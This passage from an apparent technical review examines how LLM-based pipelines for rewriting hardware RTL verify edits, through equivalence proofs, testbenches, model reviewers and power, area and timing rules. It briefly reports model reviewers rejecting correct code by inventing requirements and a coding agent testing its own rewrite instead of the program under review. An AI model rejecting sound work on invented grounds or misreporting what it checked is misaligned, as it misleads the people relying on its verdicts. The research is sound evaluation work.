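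Agents then merge the proved pieces and simplify the result. LOCA checks each new version against the previous one and finally proves the complete design equivalent to the original netlist. This final step protects against mistakes in the earlier comparisons but also limits how large a design LOCA can handle. The two proofs at the end of a run each have a 600-second limit, which was more than enough for the designs tested.

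A copy of the netlist would pass every proof without being any more readable, so Efe and colleagues also measure compression:

```
R = 1 - (Boolean operators in the new RTL) / (Boolean operators in the netlist)
```

A run succeeds if the final proof does and *R* exceeds 60%. LOCA succeeded at least once for 17 of 21 combinations of model and design, compared with 6 when the models received the whole netlist in one prompt. The following results show the range:

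| Design | Logic gates | Model | Successful runs | Best *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b01, compares two data streams | 43 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9 of 10 | 95% |
| b10, small controller | 111 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 10 | 27% |
| fifo16x8, 16-entry queue | 486 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10 of 10 | 99% |
| sasc, serial port | 882 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9 of 10 | 96% |
| serv, small processor | 1,648 | GPT-6.1-sol | 3 of 3 | 74% |
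| systemcdes, encryption circuit | 3,375 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 3 | 39% |
| spi, serial interface | 4,909 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 of 4 | 87% |

An earlier version of LOCA also recovered part of an Intel 80386 processor, with 20,794 logic gates, in one of two runs. For b10 and systemcdes, LOCA produced RTL with a complete proof, but the RTL was too close to the netlist to count as a success.

The choice of boundaries mattered a lot. On two designs, Efe and colleagues also cut the netlist with general graph-partitioning methods that did not keep related registers together. In 12 runs with two of these methods, the agents produced provably correct RTL every time, but *R* never exceeded 30%. Poor boundaries do not weaken the correctness guarantee, but they hide patterns that an agent needs to see. Because *R* counts operators in the code, these results do not measure how much circuit area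 the method could save. For instance, an edit that saves area by sharing logic between two pieces is impossible until LOCA merges them.

### Accepting a bounded proof

If a full proof is out of reach, a pipeline can accept a bounded one, as long as the designer knows what the bound covers. Wang and colleagues did this when they used ChipArc to shrink an encryption accelerator. They derived the bound from the design's own timing:

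```
bound = 2 × (longest measured operation, in cycles) + 8
```

The bound is long enough for two operations in a row. Within it, the check covers every legal input sequence. It compares the candidate's results with those of the starting design and tests the rules for the signals that start an operation and report its completion. If the solver returns "unknown", the candidate fails, so a timeout is never counted as passing the bounded check.

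The check exposed a fault that the benchmark's tests and 24 further tests had missed. After finishing an operation, the generated controller waited for its `start` signal to fall before returning to idle. If a new one-cycle `start` pulse arrived during this wait, the controller ignored it and kept reporting that it was done. The tests always left several cycles between operations, so they never produced this timing. The checker found a twelve-step counterexample, and an eight-line repair made the controller restart when the new pulse arrived.

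A bound that suits one design may be useless for another. The accelerator's starting version averaged 229 cycles per operation, so a 20-cycle check would usually have ended before the first result, and two designs that have not yet produced any output agree trivially. Wang and colleagues used a 20-cycle bound in a separate study to look for wrong designs among benchmark solutions that had passed their tests. They counted a clean result only if the outputs changed at least once within the bound.

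Even a well-chosen bound can miss faults that take many cycles to appear. For one of the wrong designs in that study, exposing the fault would take about 90,000 cycles. *NotSoTiny* (2025), a benchmark that checks model-written RTL against reference designs with a 30-cycle limit, acknowledges that it may miss faults that need a longer sequence. Raising the limit makes the checks much slower. In ChipArc's case, the bound could miss a fault that appears only in the third consecutive operation.

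A pipeline can save verification time by checking fewer candidates. RISE Project (2026) describes SALTyRN, a system that translates code from Arm vector instructions to RISC-V vector instructions. It first produces a translation that passes a bounded equivalence check, then searches for a faster version and repeats the check only on the winner. If the winner fails, the search may have spent much of its time on variations of a wrong program. An RTL pipeline could similarly use bounded checks during the search, then spend several hours attempting a full proof of the final design.

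### Checking at run time

Software can also keep the original code alongside the edit and check the edit as the program runs. Compilers already do this in simple cases. Consider a loop that updates one array using another:

```c
for (i = 0; i < n; i++)
    A[i] = A[i] * (B[i] + K);
```

A compiler can speed up this loop by vectorizing it, which means using instructions that process several elements at once. A version that handles four at a time reads `B[0]` to `B[3]` before it writes `A[0]` to `A[3]`. This is normally harmless, but if `B` begins one element before `A` in memory, `B[1]` and `A[0]` are the same location. The vectorized loop then reads the old value there, while the original loop reads the new one.

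The compiler often cannot determine where the arrays will be in memory. According to LLVM's documentation, it can add a test before the loop that checks whether the arrays overlap. If they do, the program runs the original loop. Otherwise, it runs the optimized one. The test takes only a few comparisons, but keeping both loops makes the program larger.

Language models can vectorize loops that compilers do not, but the results are hard to prove correct. *LLM-Vectorizer* (2024) describes a system that checks such loops with Alive2, the refinement checker for LLVM. To simplify the proofs, the system assumes that the arrays do not overlap and that the number of iterations is a multiple of the vector width. A program could test both conditions before entering the loop and run the original loop if either fails. The conference version, *LLM Vectorizer LLM based Verified Loop Vectorizer* (2025),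 reports that even with these assumptions, the system could verify only 38.2% of its vectorizations on TSVC, a standard set of test loops. Accepting the rest because they pass tests would be risky, since Alive2 refuted at least one loop that had passed.

When Alive2 cannot prove an edited loop correct, CoV, a system built into LLVM, inserts checks that verify the code as it runs. Before the proof attempt, CoV checks the edit's syntax and compares checksums of its results with the original's on sample runs. On 151 TSVC loops and three real applications, CoV increased vectorization coverage by 13.9% over LLVM and 10.6% over GCC, with both compilers at a high optimization setting. In the three applications, it vectorized loops that the standard optimization had left unchanged.

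Wider coverage doesn't always make a program faster, because a run-time check takes time on every run, while a proof takes time only once. The overlap test is fast because a simple condition decides whether the fast loop is safe. Where no such condition is known, the program may also have to run the original code and compare the results. That can take more time than the edit saves unless spare processor cores do the extra work. CoV runs its checks in parallel and in batches to reduce the overhead.

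A run-time check also needs a way to recover from a wrong result. The loop above overwrites `A`, so the program must save the old values before running the edited loop. If the check fails, the program can run the original loop on the saved values and still return the correct result. This approach rarely suits RTL edits, because the chip would have to contain the original circuit, the edited circuit, and logic to compare them, making it larger than a chip with only the original.

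## Tests and model judgement as weaker checks

An equivalence checker can fail on a design for reasons unrelated to the edit. *NotSoTiny* reports using one general Yosys script to compare each of 3,062 reference modules with itself. This should be the easiest kind of proof, but the script handled only 1,114 of the modules. An engineer could probably have adjusted it to handle many of the others, but an unattended pipeline has no engineer to do this. Many pipelines therefore accept edits on weaker evidence, usually a set of tests and sometimes a language model's opinion.

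### How many wrong edits get through

The damage depends on how many wrong edits the check misses, and also on how many of the proposals were wrong in the first place. Let `w` be the share of proposals that are wrong and `m` the share of wrong proposals that the check misses, and suppose the check passes every correct proposal. Then `1 - w` of all proposals are correct and pass, `wm` are wrong and pass, and

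```
wrong share of accepted edits = wm / (1 - w + wm)
```

Wang and colleagues found that the testbenches of the CVDP benchmark missed 26% of the faulty designs they tried. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, about 40% of DeepSeek R1's rewrites changed the circuit's function. At those rates, the tests would pass all 60 correct edits in a set of 100 proposals and about 10 of the 40 wrong ones, so about 15% of the accepted edits would be wrong. If 95 of the 100 proposals were wrong, the tests would pass 5 correct edits and about 25 wrong ones, so about 83% of the accepted edits would be wrong.

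| Share of proposals that are wrong | Check misses 26% | Check misses 5% | Check misses 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 15% | 3% | 0.7% |
| 80% | 51% | 17% | 4% |
| 95% | 83% | 49% | 16% |

A testbench with a good record on easy edits can thus be nearly useless on hard ones, although nothing about the testbench has changed.

In optimization, the effective `w` is often higher than the model's error rate, because the gate also requires an improvement. Suppose that 10 of the 60 correct edits save area, and that 20 of the 40 wrong ones do. Two thirds of the edits that save area are then wrong, and the same tests would leave 34% of the accepted edits wrong instead of 15%. The numbers are invented, but it is realistic for wrong edits to save area more often, since removing part of a circuit's function is an easy way to make it smaller.

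Faults also accumulate over a run. If each accepted edit has a 15% chance of adding a fault, independently of the others, and later edits never remove one, then after ten accepted edits the design has an 80% chance of containing a fault.

### Retrying until something passes

Asking the model for more proposals doesn't help with this. Each new attempt has the same chance of being wrong and meets the same tests, so an edit that passes on the twentieth attempt is as likely to be wrong as one that passes on the first. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for the chance of ending with a correct result after `N` independent attempts. For a check that passes every correct edit, it becomes:

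```
s = 1 - w + wm       (the chance that a single proposal passes)

chance of a correct result = (1 - w)/s × (1 - (1 - s)^N)
```

The second factor is the chance that anything passes at all, and it approaches 1 as the attempts go on. The first is the share of passing edits that are correct, which doesn't depend on `N` and sets a ceiling. With 95% of proposals wrong and tests that miss 26% of them, the ceiling is 17%:

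| Attempts | Correct edit accepted | Wrong edit accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 25% | 70% |
| 5 | 14% | 69% | 17% |
| 20 | 17% | 83% | 0.1% |

More attempts triple the chance of a correct result, but they more often turn a visible failure into a wrong edit that appears to succeed.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed the ceiling in experiments. They asked models to solve short programming tasks from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, and accepted any solution that passed the benchmark's own tests. They then used much larger test sets to find which accepted solutions were wrong. For some of the weaker models, the ceiling was below what GPT-4o achieved with a single attempt, so even unlimited attempts could not have matched it.

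When tasks vary in difficulty, retrying increases the share of accepted edits that are wrong. Suppose that 40% of proposals are wrong for half the designs in a project and 95% are wrong for the other half, with the same tests as before. After one attempt at each design, 35% of the accepted edits are wrong. If the pipeline retries until every design has an accepted edit, the share rises to 49%, because the easy designs finish early and the later acceptances come mostly from the hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues saw this effect in their data. They also calculated the best number of attempts, giving one point for a correct solution and subtracting points for a wrong one. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even assuming attempts were free. With a high enough penalty, it was better to make no attempts. Four points seems low for hardware,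 because nobody can patch a faulty circuit after manufacture.

A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but tests may catch a smaller share of them, probably because they are subtler. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval and found that the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Suppose that 90% of the small model's solutions are wrong and 10% of the large one's. By the formula, 12% of the small model's accepted solutions would be wrong, and 3% of the large model's. If the large model's errors were as easy to catch as the small model's, that 3% would fall to 0.2%. Anyone who changes the model in a pipeline should therefore measure `m` again. Iyengar's planning method does this with a small pilot, in which the right answers are known, and uses the results to choose the models and the number of attempts. On unseen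 tasks, it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight.

All this assumes that the attempts are independent. RTL pipelines usually send test failures back to the model, which makes later attempts more likely to be correct but also steers the model towards whatever passes those particular tests.

### An audit of designs that had passed

To measure false acceptances directly, someone has to find the wrong designs among those that passed. Wang and colleagues did this for 448 designs that ChipArc had produced for CVDP and that had passed the benchmark's official testbenches. CVDP supplies no correct designs to compare them with, so the researchers had to find references elsewhere:

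| Kind of task | Designs | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Improve working code | 39 | The original RTL, which the new design must match |
| Fix a bug that CVDP had planted | 46 | The file from the source project, without the planted bug |
| Tasks with passing designs from two separate runs | 23 | The design from the other run |
| Modify or debug existing code | 119 | The original RTL, leaving the requested change out of the comparison |

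A few designs appear in two rows, so 216 had at least one reference. The other 232 had none.

A formal tool fed the same inputs to each design and its reference and searched the first 20 cycles after reset for differences in their outputs. Some differences are not errors, so the researchers first repeated the check with explicit "unknown" values, to discard differences that came only from uninitialized registers, and then reproduced each remaining one in simulation. Finally, they read the specification and counted a difference only if it arose on inputs the specification allows and at a time when the specification defines the output. They left out two disputed cases. The tool could not run directly on 34 designs, for instance because a design had two clocks, so they used workarounds such as simulation on legal inputs.

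At least 31 of the 448 designs (7%) were wrong. The true number may be higher, because more than half had no reference and 20 cycles is a short time. Where the reference was the original code, the source project's file or a second design, 21 of the 71 conclusive comparisons exposed a wrong design. One supposed bug fix left the bug in place, so a network receiver flagged every valid packet as an error. Another design, a processor core, halted normal execution with a trap on every store instruction whose address offset had a particular bit set.

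The researchers found three of the 31 without using any reference. Many of the testbenches draw random inputs from a seed, and CVDP runs each testbench only once. The researchers reran 399 designs with 40 seeds. One design, a stopwatch, had passed the official run by luck and failed on 21 of the 40 seeds.

The 26% figure comes from a separate experiment with mutants, which are copies of a design with one small deliberate change. Some changes make no difference to behaviour, so whenever a testbench accepted a mutant, the researchers formally compared it with the original design. Of the 1,282 mutants that did behave differently, the CVDP testbenches rejected 74% and accepted the other 26%. In a sample of 40 of these missed mutants, 39 differed from the original on inputs that the specification allows, so the misses were rarely harmless. On ChipBench, another Verilog benchmark, the testbenches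 rejected 93% overall, but one caught only 35% of its mutants.

The testbenches missed errors for fairly mundane reasons:

- They held inputs steady for several cycles, so they never exercised rapid changes.
- Each test covered a single configuration of the design.
- Random tests drew too few samples.
- Some checks wrote a mismatch to the log without failing the test.

Six testbenches could not fail, including one that compared its own Python model with itself. Software benchmarks have the same problem. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) reports that the test code released with an earlier study defined checks for the MBPP tasks but never called them. All 533 supposedly correct programs passed, and so did 252 deliberately faulty ones.

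Mutants may even make a check look better than it is. In *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), twelve language models reviewed Verilog modules without running them. On the same 42 designs, they missed 28 of 504 real bugs, which other models had made while writing the code, but only 9 of 504 mutants. A mutant typically has one visibly odd symbol, whereas code containing a model's mistake looks plausible throughout. This result concerns reviewers and may not apply to testbenches, but it is a reason to treat 26% as a rough figure.

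Wang and colleagues then turned the wrong designs into new tests. For each one, they wrote a short input sequence that follows the specification and exposes the error, and simulated the reference to get the expected outputs. The new tests caught 25 of the 34 wrong designs, which included three from a second run. Most of the other nine needed something the test setup could not provide, such as a second clock.

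On the main set of 92 tasks, the new tests lowered ChipArc's average from 88.7 to 87.3. Two competing systems lost an average of 0.7 and 1.0 tasks per run, so the ranking did not change. The comparison probably favors the competitors, because most of the tests target errors that ChipArc had made. On the other two sets, ChipArc fell from 286 to 275 of 302 and from 73 to 64 of 75, but those drops were inevitable because the tests came from the designs they rejected. The weakest ChipBench testbench provides better evidence that such tests generalize. When the researchers split the mutants it had missed into halves and ran tests built from each half on the other, the tests caught 24 of 26.

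### Letting the original supply the answers

An optimization pipeline has an advantage over most of those benchmark tasks, because it starts with a working design. The pipeline can run the original on any input and record the right output, so nobody has to work out the expected values. This is called differential testing, and Ping, Li and colleagues (2026), in *POET*, use it as the gate for a system that rewrites RTL to save power. POET makes its tests in four steps:

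1. A language model reads the original and writes a structured specification, covering the inputs and outputs, the reset behaviour and the function.
2. From the specification, the model picks test scenarios, including boundary and corner cases, and writes a sequence of inputs for each.
3. A simulator runs the original on those inputs and records every output.
4. A fixed template combines inputs and outputs into a testbench, which POET uses only if the original passes it.

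Each rewrite has to pass the testbench, with up to three attempts at repair, before POET synthesizes it. The model never predicts an output, because that would require tracking a circuit's registers cycle by cycle, which models do poorly. The search runs for ten rounds of ten new candidates each and favours rewrites with low power.

With GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, POET produced a correct final design for all 40 circuits in Lu and colleagues' benchmark, and no competing method produced a lower-power design for any of them. Ping and colleagues confirmed correctness with both simulation and Yosys equivalence checking. When they let the model write the whole testbench, including the expected outputs, only 35 of the 40 final designs were correct.

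POET treats passing the testbench as equivalence, but a pass covers only the inputs tested. The model generates those inputs from its own summary of the design, so the tests will probably miss any behaviour the summary leaves out. Sixteen inputs fully cover the lookup table discussed earlier, but no testbench can come close to covering every input to a circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers. The perfect score is good evidence for small designs like those in the benchmark, which include simple comparators and adders. But Yosys could evidently check those designs, so a pipeline could have used the tests to discard bad candidates quickly and required a proof for the rest.

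Running a model's tests on the original design is worthwhile even when the original doesn't supply the expected answers. In *Verify the Verifier* (2026), a model wrote assertions (statements about a circuit's signals that should always hold) to expose planted bugs. Of the 167 assertions that reached formal verification, only 71 were usable, and 86 were false alarms that the correct design also violated. Some of these false alarms looked convincing in simulation because they failed on the faulty design and held on the correct one in the same test. A formal check on the correct design removed all 86.

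### Asking a model whether two versions agree

In large software projects, even running the tests can be expensive, because each project needs its own working environment. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, studied whether an agent can judge two patches by reading alone. It could search the project's files but not run its code. The researchers collected 170 difficult pairs, many of them patches that look alike although only one works, and compared free reasoning with a structured form. The structured form made the agent state what each patch changes, trace each test through the code, and only then give a verdict. With Claude Opus 4.5, the results were:

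| | Free reasoning | Structured reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs judged correctly | 78.2% | 88.8% |
| Equivalent pairs judged correctly | 78.0% | 93.0% |
| Different pairs judged correctly | 78.6% | 82.9% |
| Average number of steps | 10 | 28 |

In one pair, both patches seemed to print the last two digits of a year. One called `format`, which the agent assumed was Python's built-in function when it reasoned freely. The structured form led it to look up the definition and find that the file defines its own `format`, which would crash on that input.

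Even the structured version would be a weak gate, because it accepts 17% of non-equivalent pairs and rejects 7% of equivalent ones. At these rates, if 40% of proposals were wrong, 11% of accepted edits would be wrong, and if 95% of proposals were wrong, 78% of accepted edits would be. These pairs were unusually hard, and newer models may do better. Accuracy reached 93% on 200 randomly chosen patches, each compared with a known correct one. However, Ugare and Chandra count two patches as equivalent if the project's tests give the same results for both, so even a perfect judge by this standard would miss whatever the tests miss.

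In Mahmud's benchmark, twelve models judged single Verilog modules as correct or faulty, given the specification. Eleven of them missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules. This rate is not comparable to the 26% that CVDP's testbenches missed, because Mahmud's benchmark includes only faulty modules that had failed their own testbenches. It therefore doesn't measure how well models catch faults that tests miss, which are the faults that matter most in a pipeline that already runs tests.

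The models' more common mistake was to reject good code. Depending on the model, they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules, often because they misapplied Verilog's rules about bit widths or invented requirements that the specification did not contain. The best reviewers, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were right about 97% of the time. Several weaker models were more accurate when they had to give their reasons before the verdict instead of after it. GPT-4.1, for example, went from 70% to 86%. When the verdict came first, a few answers began with "correct" and then explained why the module was faulty.

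Farrag found a similar pattern in short Python and Java programs. Six models accepted only about 1% of faulty programs. They rejected 10.6% of the programs labelled correct when asked only for a verdict, and 16.0% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. Many of those rejections turned out to be justified, because 79 of the programs labelled correct had real defects. Without those programs, the rates fell to 3.7% and 5.9%.

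The proposed fixes were useful for faulty programs, where 93.1% passed the tests. For programs labelled correct, 17.5% of the fixes failed the tests or did not run, rising to 28.9% after Farrag removed those that had real defects. A reviewer's fix therefore needs to pass the same checks as any other edit.

Asking a model the same question several times has limited value because models tend to repeat their mistakes. Mahmud took five answers per module from each of three models and used the majority verdict, which did not improve accuracy for any of them. All five answers agreed in over 90% of cases. Iyengar shows that extra votes make accepted answers less reliable whenever they raise the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. On a set of mathematics problems, going from one vote to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of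 right ones from 93.1% to 95.5%, so accepted answers became slightly less reliable. Nine votes did help on a set of hard science questions, where they cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

A correct verdict can also rest on a faulty argument. Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, asked two strong models whether an optimized loop matched the original. Both correctly said yes, but one argued that certain variables are equal in both programs at the start of every pass through the outer loop. In a trial run, one of those variables was 0 in the original and 5 in the optimized version at the start of the second pass. Five models then wrote their arguments in a format that a program can check. The checker accepted 56.4% of the proofs at first and 80% once the models could revise them using its error messages. When the models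 judged individual steps themselves, they accepted 27 of 411 that a solver refuted. An accepted proof gives a pipeline a checked argument for equivalence, which a model's verdict does not, although these experiments used two small, purpose-built languages.

### Using a model's opinion to order the checks

A model's judgement is safer when it is used only to choose which edit to check next. If every edit still needs a proof before it is accepted, a poor ranking wastes time and may leave a good edit unchecked when the budget runs out, but it cannot cause a wrong edit to be accepted.

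Models are reasonably good at ranking candidate edits. In one of Iyengar's data sets, which covers real software bugs, a model scored a working patch above a broken one for the same bug about 75% of the time. For such a pair, checking in order of score would find the working patch after 1.25 checks on average, compared with 1.5 in random order. The saving grows when there are more candidates and each proof takes an hour. Comparing candidates directly can work better. When Mahmud showed Gemini 3.1 Pro a correct and a faulty module together, it picked the correct one for 98% of pairs, whichever came first. Weaker models often changed their answer when the order was swapped, so a pipeline that uses them should ask in both orders.

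The same scores do harm when a pipeline uses them to reject edits and has no alternatives. In Iyengar's data, a single patch fixed the bug 32.5% of the time. Discarding patches that scored below 0.5 lowered the success rate to 25.1%, because some of the discarded patches worked and nothing replaced them. The best policy was to ignore the score with one patch, apply a lenient threshold with two, and become stricter from four onwards.

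A reviewer's objection can also become solid evidence if it names a specific input. The pipeline can run both versions on that input, and if the outputs differ where they should agree, the input is a counterexample even if the reviewer's reasoning was poor. This is partly how the 79 defective "correct" programs were found. In 29 of 39 cases from one round of checks, a model that rejected the program had named the actual defect. The pipeline should run the input itself rather than rely on the reviewer to do it. When Farrag let a coding agent execute code while reviewing, the agent ran commands in 171 of 300 reviews, but in 168 of those it tested only its own rewritten version, not the program it was supposed to judge.

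## Power, area and timing measurements as the second condition

An equivalence proof shows that an edit is harmless but not that it is useful, since an exact copy of the original would also pass. To check whether the edit is useful, the pipeline synthesizes it and measures its power, area and timing. These measurements are weaker evidence than a proof because a saving can shrink, disappear or become a loss under a different synthesis tool, cell library, clock target or workload, whereas equivalence doesn't depend on the tool.

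### What the measurements depend on

For a fair comparison, the pipeline must synthesize both versions with the same tool, settings, library and clock. To measure power, a simulator runs the netlist on the workload and counts how often each signal switches, and a power tool combines the counts with the library's figures for each cell. Switching accounts for the part called dynamic power:

```
dynamic power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency
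```

Activity is how often signals switch per clock tick, and capacitance depends on how much wiring and how many transistors those signals drive. An RTL edit normally doesn't change voltage or clock frequency, so it saves dynamic power by reducing activity or capacitance. The rest of the power is leakage, which tends to rise and fall with area.

The lookup table that replaces `10 + sel*3` shows how much the settings matter. Lu and colleagues synthesized both versions in three ways:

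| Tool and setting | Area of version A (µm²) | Area of version B (µm²) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial tool, standard effort, 0.1 ns clock | 56.39 | 49.74 | 12% |
| Commercial tool, highest effort, 1 ns clock | 39.37 | 38.04 | 3% |
| Yosys (open source) | 42.56 | 37.24 | 12% |

At the highest effort and with a relaxed clock, both versions use 18 cells, and the power saving drops from 11% to 2%. Version B is still better, but someone who saw only the first row would greatly overestimate its advantage.

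Whether an edit counts as an improvement can depend on the clock target alone. RTL-OPT, a benchmark by Lu and colleagues, pairs 36 inefficient designs with versions that engineers improved by hand. With the commercial tool at its highest effort setting, 35 of the improved versions were clearly better at a clock period of 1 nanosecond. At 0.1 nanoseconds, 24 were clearly better, and the other 12 improved one measurement but worsened another.

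Cell libraries differ too, and researchers don't always use the one a manufacturer would. Cuyckens and colleagues chose a public 45-nanometre library so that no confidential factory data would reach the language model. A saving measured with it is only indirect evidence about a modern 3-nanometre chip.

### Three acceptance rules

Even with reliable measurements, a pipeline needs a rule for edits that improve one quantity and worsen another. Chang and colleagues use the thresholds described earlier:

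```
accept if   power < power of the last accepted version
and         area ≤ 1.10 × area of the original
and         WNS ≥ 0 at the target clock
```

They set the clock period to 1.2 times the delay of the original design's slowest path. An edit can therefore slow that path by up to 20% without penalty, but it gets no credit for speeding it up.

Cuyckens and colleagues instead multiply three ratios, with the original design as the baseline:

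```
figure of merit = (area / area₀) × (power / power₀) × (delay / delay₀)
```

The original scores 1, and lower is better. An edit that cuts area by 10% and power by 20% but adds 10% to the delay scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.792, so the rule accepts it if the current best scores higher. The rule doesn't limit area, power or delay individually, so a version with twice the area would score better than the original if it used less than half the power at the same speed.

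The synthesis tool measures delay by finding the shortest clock period a version can meet, then synthesizes the version again at that speed to get its area and power. Measuring power at each version's top speed probably makes the product less sensitive to speed than it looks, because a faster version switches more often per second, and the resulting rise in power partly cancels the drop in delay.

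Dr. RTL, the system that Fang and colleagues built to improve timing, uses a weighted sum. Xiong and colleagues adopted the same score, where a higher value is better:

```
gain  = (original − new) / original

score = 0.50 × gain in WNS + 0.35 × gain in TNS + 0.15 × gain in area
        − 0.50 if area grows by more than 10%
```

In one of Xiong and colleagues' runs, an encryption circuit's WNS went from −0.70 to −0.52 nanoseconds, its TNS from −913 to −685, and its area from 33,755 to 31,071 square micrometres. These are gains of 25.7%, 25.1% and 8.0%. The score excludes power and adds the weighted gains, 0.129 + 0.088 + 0.012, for a total of about 0.23.

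The score can be computed only if the original design misses its clock, because otherwise the gain in WNS would involve dividing by zero. Xiong and colleagues follow Dr. RTL in setting the clock period to 0.1 nanoseconds, which practically no design can meet. *TicTacBench* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes another benchmark for the same setting, because it tests designs under stress without checking whether they meet a realistic deadline. The clock period also affects the size of the percentage gain. The encryption circuit's slowest path shortened from about 0.80 to 0.62 nanoseconds, which is a 26% gain in WNS with a 0.1-nanosecond clock period. If the tool had produced the same circuits with a 0.5-nanosecond period, WNS would have gone from −0.30 to −0.12, a gain of 60%.

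A single design can noticeably change an average of such percentages. *LLM-Assisted Co-Optimization of RTL and Synthesis Algorithms via Bottleneck Analysis* reports an average WNS improvement of 103% over 16 designs. The average can exceed 100% because some designs ended with time to spare. One went from −8.9 to +18 nanoseconds, an improvement of about 300%. Without that design, the average would be about 90%.

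The three rules can disagree about the same edit:

| Edit | Thresholds | Product | Dr. RTL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area −10%, power −20%, delay +10% | accept | 0.79, accept | −0.08, reject |
| Area +5%, power +20%, delay −15% | reject | 1.07, reject | 0.13, accept |
| Divider: area +23%, power −55%, delay unchanged | reject | 0.56, accept | −0.54, reject |

The first two edits are invented. Their Dr. RTL scores assume that the original's slowest path takes 1 nanosecond and that TNS changes in proportion to WNS. The divider edit is real. *AUTOGATE* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from NVIDIA and the University of Maryland that rewrote the divider to save power. Both versions only just meet the same clock, so the table treats their delays as equal.

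Each verdict on the divider makes sense for some chip. Halving the power could easily justify a somewhat larger divider in a battery-powered sensor, but not in a chip that contains thousands of dividers and has no room left. The designer therefore has to choose the rule before the search starts, because the model will produce the kind of edits that the rule favors.

### Clock gating

AutoGate and the flow from Chang and colleagues both save power mainly through clock gating. Normally the clock signal reaches every register on every tick, which uses power even when the register's value stays the same. A clock-gating cell sits between the clock and a group of registers and blocks the tick when none of them needs to change.

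Engineers seldom insert these cells by hand. The synthesis tool adds them when the code states a condition for updating a register:

```verilog
// No condition, so the register receives every tick
always @(posedge clk)
  q <= d;

// The tool can block the clock while en is 0
always @(posedge clk)
  if (en) q <= d;
```

The two versions are equivalent only if `d` already equals `q` whenever `en` is 0. Finding such a signal requires understanding what the circuit does, which is why a language model can help. The model can also pick the wrong signal, in which case the register keeps an old value when it should take a new one, an error the equivalence check is meant to catch.

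Each gating cell takes up area and uses some power, so it is worth adding only if it serves several register bits and blocks the clock often. It can block a tick only when all the registers it serves hold their values. If two registers each stay unchanged on 90% of ticks, one cell can block the clock for both on 90% of ticks when they change on the same ticks, but on only 80% when they never change together.

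Splitting a register can help for the same reason. In an 8-bit counter that increments every tick, the lowest bit always changes, so a single cell for the whole counter never blocks the clock. The upper four bits change only once every 16 ticks, so a separate cell can block their clock for the other 15.

### Four agents with one technique each

In the flow by Chang and colleagues at the Korean university KAIST, a language model first describes the operations a design can perform, such as encrypting one block, and combines them into three test workloads. Idle only waits, Typical mixes operations with waiting, and Peak runs operations back to back. The user picks one as the target.

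The flow then ranks groups of registers by how much clock activity they waste:

```
waste = bits × (share of ticks received − share of ticks on which the value changes)
```

A 32-bit register that receives every tick but changes on only 10% of them scores 32 × (1 − 0.1) = 28.8. Each agent gets the 20 groups with the highest scores and instructions for one technique:

1. Add an update condition to a register that has none.
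2. Tighten an existing condition so that it holds less often.
3. Split a register whose bits change at different rates.
4. Rearrange a calculation so that a register needs fewer updates. In a multiplier that shifts one of its inputs on every step, for example, the agent can leave the stored input alone and shift a copy on its way to the adder.

The agents work in turn, with ten submissions each, under the equivalence check and thresholds already described. Their average power saving of 23.6% compares with 4.1% for a commercial clock-gating tool, but the savings varied widely:

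| Design | Registers gated at the start | Idle | Typical | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES encryption | 25% | 59% | 50% | 23% |
| AES decryption | 81% | 38% | 31% | 28% |
| UART (serial port) | 80% | 26% | 41% | 19% |
| SD card controller | 95% | 16% | 3% | 6% |
| RISC-V processor core | 97% | 6% | 3% | 4% |

The largest savings came from the encryption circuit, where the synthesis tool had found few conditions it could use. A team whose code already has good clock gating should expect results closer to those in the last two rows.

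The commercial tool saved power only on the UART. For a 32-bit register there, it added comparison logic and blocked the clock only when the input had been zero for two consecutive cycles. The agents identified two existing bus signals that already show when the input is valid. The agents' UART designs grew by at most 2.9%, while the commercial tool's grew by 4.3% to 6.8%. Chang and colleagues rejected some of the tool's changes to other designs because the equivalence checker could not verify them.

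Giving each agent a single technique seems to have mattered. An agent that received all four sets of instructions in its prompt applied at most one technique per run and saved 8.5%. When the instructions were in separate files that it could open, it did not open them in any of the 15 runs.

### AutoGate and larger designs

AutoGate applies the same idea to designs too large for a model to read at once. One of its targets, NVIDIA's open-source AI accelerator NVDLA, has about 103,000 lines of code in 135 files. The system works in four stages:

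1. **Find the waste.** AutoGate synthesizes the whole design once, runs a power analysis, and traces the power back to lines of RTL. It picks the modules that offer the most savings and records their inputs from a simulation of the full design, so that it can test each module alone on realistic activity.
2. **Group the registers.** A clustering program finds registers that stay unchanged on the same ticks. It works through traces of millions of cycles, which a language model could not do reliably, and gives the model a short report.
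3. **Rewrite.** Agents rewrite the modules, starting with those at the bottom of the hierarchy. Each produces versions with many small groups, fewer medium ones, or only the best groups.
4. **Verify, then select.** Every version must pass a syntax check, simulation, a formal equivalence check and a timing check. Among those that pass, AutoGate picks the one with the lowest dynamic power that stays within the area and timing limits. If none qualifies, it keeps the original module. It checks the design again after merging modules.

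Wang and colleagues ran AutoGate with Claude Opus 4.7. They measured each result against the original design, with the synthesis tool's own automatic clock gating at its most aggressive setting for both. On six small designs, dynamic power fell by 49% on average:

| Design | Dynamic power | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit counter | −55% | +2% |
| Booth multiplier | −86% | −35% |
| Divider | −59% | +23% |
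| AES encryption | −24% | +0.4% |
| Deframer | −18% | +1% |
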